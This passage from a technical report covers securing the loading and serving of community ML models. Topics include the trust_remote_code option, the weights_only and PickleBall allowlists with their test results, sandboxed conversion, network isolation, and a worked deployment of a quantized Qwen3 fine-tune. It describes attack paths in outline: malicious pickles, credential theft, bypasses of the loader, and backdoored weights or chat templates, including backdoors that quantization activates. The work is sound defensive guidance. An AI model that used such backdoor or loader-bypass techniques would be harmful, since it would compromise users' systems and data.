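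In *Dataset scripts are no longer supported*, a forum user with the same kind of error was advised to go back to an older version of the library. That makes the dataset work again, but it also restores the option to run dataset scripts and leaves the user without later security fixes. *Cannot load Conll2003* offers a better solution, a copy of the dataset that needs no script. However, the copy is in a different account, so the user has to decide whether to trust its owner.

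#### The case for keeping the option

Removing `trust_remote_code` from Transformers would be harder. A dataset can usually be converted to a format that contains only data, but a new model architecture always needs code. Without the option, users would have to wait for the Transformers developers to review and add that code, or find their own way to run it. Siddiq and colleagues found that developers already copy repositories, edit model files by hand and change the library itself to avoid the option. These workarounds can run the same code without any warning, and they are difficult to maintain.

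An explicit option also makes rules easier to enforce, because a leaderboard can forbid it and a company can search its code for places where someone has turned it on. These are good reasons to keep the option for new architectures, while removing it wherever a data-only format would do.

They are not good reasons to keep the current name. Changing it overnight would break existing programs, but Hugging Face could keep the old name working for several versions while the library showed a warning.

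## Evaluations of restricted loading and isolation

Scanners miss some malicious files, and users sometimes turn on options they misunderstand, but restricted loading and isolation can still help in these cases. A restricted loader refuses calls that aren't on its allowlist, whether or not a scanner recognised them, and isolation limits what an attacker's code can reach if it runs anyway. Researchers have tested restricted loaders on hundreds of models, while the evidence for isolation comes mostly from incidents and demonstrations.

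### Models that weights_only refuses

PyTorch's `weights_only` setting also blocks some harmless models. Kellas and colleagues were able to inspect 1,426 of the 1,500 most popular Hugging Face repositories that offered only pickle files. In 219 repositories (15.4 percent), at least one model needed something outside PyTorch's default allowlist. These repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month.

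Only 36 functions and classes, many from large libraries such as NumPy, caused all these refusals. According to PyTorch, files that hold plain tensors load as before, but files that store a whole model object fail to load. NumPy arrays load only if the user adds the missing names to the allowlist.

A user who adds a function to an allowlist needs to know that it is harmless whatever arguments the file supplies. Trail of Bits used four criteria for Fickling's allowlist: an import must not lead to code execution, read or change parts of other objects, import anything further, or start another deserialization. Few people who download a model could check a library function against these criteria.

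Library developers sometimes disable restricted loading for their users. Flair, a library for labelling words in text, turns `weights_only` off because its models need functions that are not on the loader's allowlist. Hugging Face's pickle scanner also flagged one Flair model with more than a million downloads. Kellas and colleagues had to read both the model's pickle instructions and the library's source code to establish that it was harmless.

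### How PickleBall derives an allowlist

PyTorch applies the same default allowlist to every model. PickleBall, by Kellas and colleagues, derives a separate allowlist for each library's model class. It generates the allowlist from the library's source code, so the result doesn't depend on the untrusted model file.

Suppose a library defines a `Model` class with one attribute, a `Tensor`. The `Tensor` class has a `__reduce__` method that returns a function for reading weights from a file.

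1. PickleBall starts with `Model`. The class has no `__reduce__` method, so PickleBall adds `Model` itself to the list of allowed imports. It then puts any subclasses and the types of all attributes, here `Tensor`, in a queue.
2. It takes `Tensor` from the queue and finds the `__reduce__` method. It adds the weight-reading function to the allowed imports and also to a second, shorter list of functions that a file may call.
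3. It continues until the queue is empty. This took between 9 and 30 seconds per library in the tests, and only has to happen again when the library changes.
4. When the user loads a model, PickleBall replaces Python's pickle module and enforces both lists. A file that tries to call `print` fails, because nothing in `Model` needs it.

PickleBall can replace an unlisted import with an inert placeholder and raise an error only if something tries to use it. This helps with models that carry leftover training details, such as optimizer settings, that aren't used to produce answers.

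#### Results on 336 models

Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on the same 252 harmless and 84 malicious models they had used for the scanners. Both PickleBall and `weights_only` blocked all 84 malicious models. PickleBall loaded 79.8 percent of the harmless ones, and `weights_only` loaded 62.3 percent.

| Library | Harmless models | Loaded with `weights_only` | Loaded with PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
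| YOLOv11 (images) | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| YOLOv5 (images) | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| flair (text labelling) | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote (audio) | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| MeloTTS (speech) | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| 11 other libraries | 149 | 149 | 149 |
| Total | 252 | 157 | 201 |

`weights_only` loaded every model from 12 libraries and none from the other four, so how much it disrupts a team depends almost entirely on which library the team uses. The disruption is usually small for current language models, because most major developers release safetensors files.

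The two YOLO libraries account for 44 of the 51 harmless models that PickleBall refused to load. The cause was inconsistent naming. For example, a model would refer to `models.common.Conv` when the allowlist had `yolov5.models.common.Conv`. If better name matching fixed all 44, PickleBall would load 97 percent of the harmless models.

PickleBall increased the time spent reading pickles by 2.62 percent on average. The comparison used Python's slower implementation of pickle, not the optimised one written in C, so the slowdown against an ordinary load could be larger. The slowdown would still hardly matter, since the median increase was less than half a millisecond.

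#### What the perfect score leaves open

PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious files, which is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a miss rate of up to 3.5 percent. The choice of files matters more than the sample size, because none was designed to get past PickleBall.

PickleBall's lists are also longer than they need to be. For YOLOv11, it allowed 1,816 imports when the models used 63, and 61 callable functions when they used 11. An attacker might be able to combine permitted functions into something harmful. Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack but do not rule one out.

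In July 2026, Pradhan and colleagues showed that code an attacker supplies with a model can defeat `weights_only` by replacing an allowlisted component. The attack requires replacing part of the libraries on the user's machine, so it falls outside PickleBall's guarantee, which assumes those libraries are genuine.

PickleBall also takes some work to set up, since five of the 16 libraries needed source edits before its analysis tool could read them. Fickling is easier to adopt because one line of code makes Python check every pickle import against Fickling's allowlist. Trail of Bits reported that Fickling caught every malicious file in its test and accepted 99 percent of the clean ones. Fickling's false alarm rates were far higher in independent tests, so teams should try it on their own models first.

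### Converting a pickle in a disposable environment

A team that needs an old pickle model can convert it to safetensors once and keep pickle off its production servers. The conversion itself has to read the pickle, so it belongs in an environment the team can throw away:

1. Download the file, record its hash and copy it to a temporary virtual machine with no credentials and no network connection.
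2. Load the file with `weights_only=True` and save the tensors as safetensors.
3. Copy out only the new weight file and destroy the machine.
4. In a separate environment, check that the tensors' names and shapes match the model's configuration, then run the model on a few known examples.

The temporary machine is useful even with the restricted loader on, because the loader can have flaws, such as the memory errors OSV listed in January 2026. If the restricted loader refuses a model the team still wants, they can try an ordinary load inside the temporary machine, where there is little to steal.

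Each model needs to be loaded on a fresh machine. In HiddenLayer's imitation of the Hugging Face conversion service, code from one malicious model stayed active and could alter the next user's weights.

Conversion removes the pickle from production, but malicious code that runs during the process can change the weights, as with the conversion bot. The method is also less suited to some models, such as YOLO, because their files may store complete Python objects and the team then needs matching model code from the library to use the extracted weights.

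There is good evidence for safetensors as the target format for conversion. Trail of Bits audited the safetensors library in 2023, and EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* cites the result as grounds for making the format the default. SecurityBrief reports that safetensors has since joined the PyTorch Foundation's projects. The evidence for converting files in a disposable environment is only indirect and comes from attacks on services that converted files without enough isolation.

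### Isolating the model server

Models stored as safetensors still need isolation, because flaws such as the `config.json` one in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2289* don't depend on the weight format.

*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* argues that a model is expected to interact with its host in only a few predictable ways, which makes a strict allowlist practical. A typical server has to read its weights, use the graphics card and answer requests on one port, so operators can block most other access.

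#### Containers and stronger sandboxes

A container gives a program its own view of files and processes, but the program still uses the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who takes it over must also break through the virtualization software to reach the host.

When Saraf and Balassiano tested a malicious model on Google's service, a container limited what the model could reach in the rest of the cloud. But one version of the fake Qwen2 mining script could break out of a container.

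Graphics cards make strong isolation harder. A model server has to communicate with the card's driver, so the sandbox has to allow that access, and a flaw in the driver could let an attacker escape.

Stronger isolation can add little overhead. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux sandbox that restricts a process's files, network connections and system calls without administrator rights. The sandbox added about 5 milliseconds to start-up, and the database Redis ran at its normal speed inside it. Wang and Zheng built it for code run by AI agents, and the Redis result may not apply to a model running on a graphics card, so a team would have to measure the overhead on its own server.

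#### No outbound network

Blocking outgoing connections prevents a reverse shell from reaching the attacker, a small payload from downloading a larger one, and stolen data from leaving by the usual routes. Most of the malicious checkpoints in the incident reports depended on at least one of these three steps.

Exempting Hugging Face from a firewall rule that blocks outbound traffic would weaken the rule considerably, since JFrog's fake Llama model uploaded stolen credentials there. It is safer to download the files on another machine and give the server no internet access. In its statement to CERT/CC, Hugging Face recommends setting `HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1` on machines that work from pre-fetched weights. That setting stops Hugging Face's own libraries from fetching anything, but malicious code can ignore it, so the server also needs a firewall rule.

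Traffic inside the organisation also needs limits. PyTorch's security policy warns that its features for distributing work across machines have no authorization and accept connections from anywhere. Anyone who can reach a program using these features over the network can make it run code.

A network block on the server still lets the model's answers through, because the server's purpose is to deliver them. The block would not have protected someone who pasted the `Mir2k` command into PowerShell on their own computer.

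#### No credentials and read-only storage

A server that only runs a model does not need a hub token, cloud keys or an administrator account. The intruder in the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face used credentials like these to spread.

Removing credentials doesn't protect the prompts and documents that users send. PyTorch's policy advises against giving sensitive data to an untrusted model, even inside a sandbox. Taken literally, this would rule out community models for many business uses. The rule is sensible for an unchecked model. After the checks, the team has to decide how much trust the results justify.

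Read-only storage prevents code on one server from altering a checkpoint that other servers will load. This matters most for caches shared by several programs. The threat can also come from a colleague. PyTorch's developers cite an incident in which an intern at ByteDance reportedly attacked a training cluster by putting malicious code in checkpoints. Software that needs to write temporary files can use a small private folder that is erased when the server restarts.

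#### Watching what a model does

An isolated environment can also record a model's system calls. Ali and Case point out that such a record doesn't show whether a call came from the model, the framework or the environment, so their system links each call to the model operation that caused it. It raised no false alarms on the models Kellas and colleagues had collected.

### Official guidance and current defaults

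In March 2026 the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) revised its guidance on AI supply chains with seven partner agencies, including the US National Security Agency and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, New Zealand's copy of the guidance, recommends formats that can't execute code, safe loading flags, hash checks and a registry of the exact model versions an organisation has tested and approved.

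The guidance describes choosing a reputable source as simple and effective, but still recommends treating everything from the web as untrusted. It also warns that the effectiveness of security tools is hard to verify. It notes that AI accelerators add risk through their drivers and firmware, and recommends signed versions of both.

Some of its other advice is weaker. It says safe formats and flags rarely have significant downsides, which is true for most language models but not for users of YOLO or flair. It also suggests compressing a model to disrupt hidden malware. Quantization is a form of compression, and researchers have built backdoors that quantization activates, so a team that follows this advice should test the model after compressing it.

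The US cybersecurity agency CISA is not among the partners. It published separate guidance on AI agents with the NSA and agencies from four other countries on 1 May 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*. That guidance is relevant when a self-hosted model can use tools.

Transformers already follows much of this advice by default. It loads safetensors weights when available, leaves `trust_remote_code` off and, according to Hugging Face's *Models*, sets `weights_only=True` for pickle files. Its weak default is that it doesn't pin the model revision to a commit.

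### Serving a quantized community fine-tune

Suppose a small team wants to use a community fine-tune of Qwen3-8B to answer questions about customer documents. The most popular version is a 4-bit GGUF file uploaded by a third party that neither trained nor fine-tuned the model.

1. **Choose the source.** The team follows the model card back to the fine-tuner's own repository and finds the full-precision safetensors files. It confirms the account through the fine-tuner's website. This can expose a look-alike, but the fine-tuner may still be dishonest or may have lost control of the account.

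2. **Download one version.** On a machine without credentials, the team downloads a specific commit and records the hash of every file. It leaves out pickle and Python files, which this model doesn't need. Later changes to the repository can no longer affect the team, although anything harmful in this version remains.

3. **Inspect the files.** A scanner looks for known malware. The team also checks the size, since 8 billion parameters at 16 bits should take up about 16 GB, and compares the chat template line by line with Qwen's original. It searches the configuration for references to other repositories. These checks can find a fake model or an altered template, but they say nothing about the weights' behaviour.

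4. **Compare the weights with Qwen3-8B.** A close match supports the stated origin, and unrelated weights would be a reason to stop. A backdoor could still be among the many small changes that fine-tuning makes.

5. **Make the GGUF file.** The team quantizes the model in a disposable environment with no network. The unknown converter is no longer involved, so its template and any program hidden after the weights are gone too. A backdoor designed to appear after quantization would survive.

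6. **Test the finished file.** The team puts the same 500 realistic questions to the original Qwen model, the full-precision fine-tune and the new GGUF file. It reads the answers that differ most. This should reveal frequent bad behaviour and large changes from quantization. If one realistic question in 1,000 contained a trigger, however, the test would have only a 39 percent chance of including it.

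7. **Deploy it.** The server checks the file's hash before loading, then runs an up-to-date version of llama.cpp as an unprivileged user, with read-only storage and no outbound network. An altered file fails the hash check. A flaw in the GGUF parser or the graphics driver could still give an attacker control, but with little to steal except the customers' documents.

8. **Keep watching.** The team logs blocked connections and samples the model's answers, with access controls on the logs because they contain customer data. When researchers publish hashes of malicious files, it compares them with its registry. This can catch an attack that nobody knew about at approval, after some damage has already happened.

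The team should also deny this model access to tools that can send messages or run commands. A hidden instruction would then have little effect unless someone was tricked into acting on it.

If the fine-tuner had published only a GGUF file, the team could still review its template and remove any data after the weights. But the team would have no full-precision version to compare the file with, which is a good reason to choose another model for customer documents.

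### The cost for small teams

A team can write the settings for most of the isolation measures once and reuse them. As a rough estimate, the first deployment might take a day or two of extra work and each later model a few hours, mostly to read the template and compare answers. Disk space and a temporary machine cost comparatively little.

A team that can't do all of this should start by removing credentials and blocking outbound connections, because these steps limit the damage from unforeseen attacks. Recording hashes and using a format without pickle take only minutes more. Comparing weights and searching for triggers require more expertise and give less certain results, so a team could reasonably skip them for a model that drafts marketing text and has no tools.

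### The case for original publishers only

A simpler policy is to accept models only from the organisation that trained them. None of the malicious repositories in the public incident reports came from an established developer's own account, so this rule alone would have blocked all of them. It also removes the need to investigate a chain of fine-tuners and converters. A team that needs a smaller file can quantize the official one.

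The policy excludes useful specialised models and nearly all models that don't refuse requests. It also doesn't protect users if someone takes over an official account or the hub. Hundreds of models from large companies still use pickle. For a community fine-tune, the original publisher is the fine-tuner, who may be anonymous.

Downloading models from their original publishers is still the best default for small teams, especially when a model handles customer data or controls tools. A community model should offer a clear benefit to justify the extra checks.

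### Attack paths and controls

The table assumes that the team uses each control correctly. "Stops" means that the control blocks the usual form of an attack, since software flaws have sometimes made it possible to bypass these controls. Safe loading means using safetensors or a restricted loader, with `trust_remote_code` off.

| Attack path | Original publisher only | Scan and template review | Safe loading | Pinned commit and hashes | Isolated server | Behaviour tests |
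|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious call in a pickle | Lowers risk | May detect | Stops | No effect | Limits damage | No effect |
| Python code in the repository | Lowers risk | May detect | Stops | No effect | Limits damage | No effect |
| Memory flaw in a loader | Lowers risk | No effect | Lowers risk | No effect | Limits damage | No effect |
| Look-alike account | Stops | No effect | No effect | No effect | Limits damage | No effect |
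| Files replaced after approval | No effect | Only if repeated | No effect | Stops | Limits damage | Only if repeated |
| Local copy altered | No effect | Only if repeated | No effect | Stops | Lowers risk | Only if repeated |
| Altered chat template | Lowers risk | May detect | No effect | No effect | Limits damage | May detect |
| Backdoor in the weights | Lowers risk | No effect | No effect | No effect | Limits damage | May detect |
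| Harmful command in an answer, run by the user | Lowers risk | May detect | No effect | No effect | No effect | May detect |
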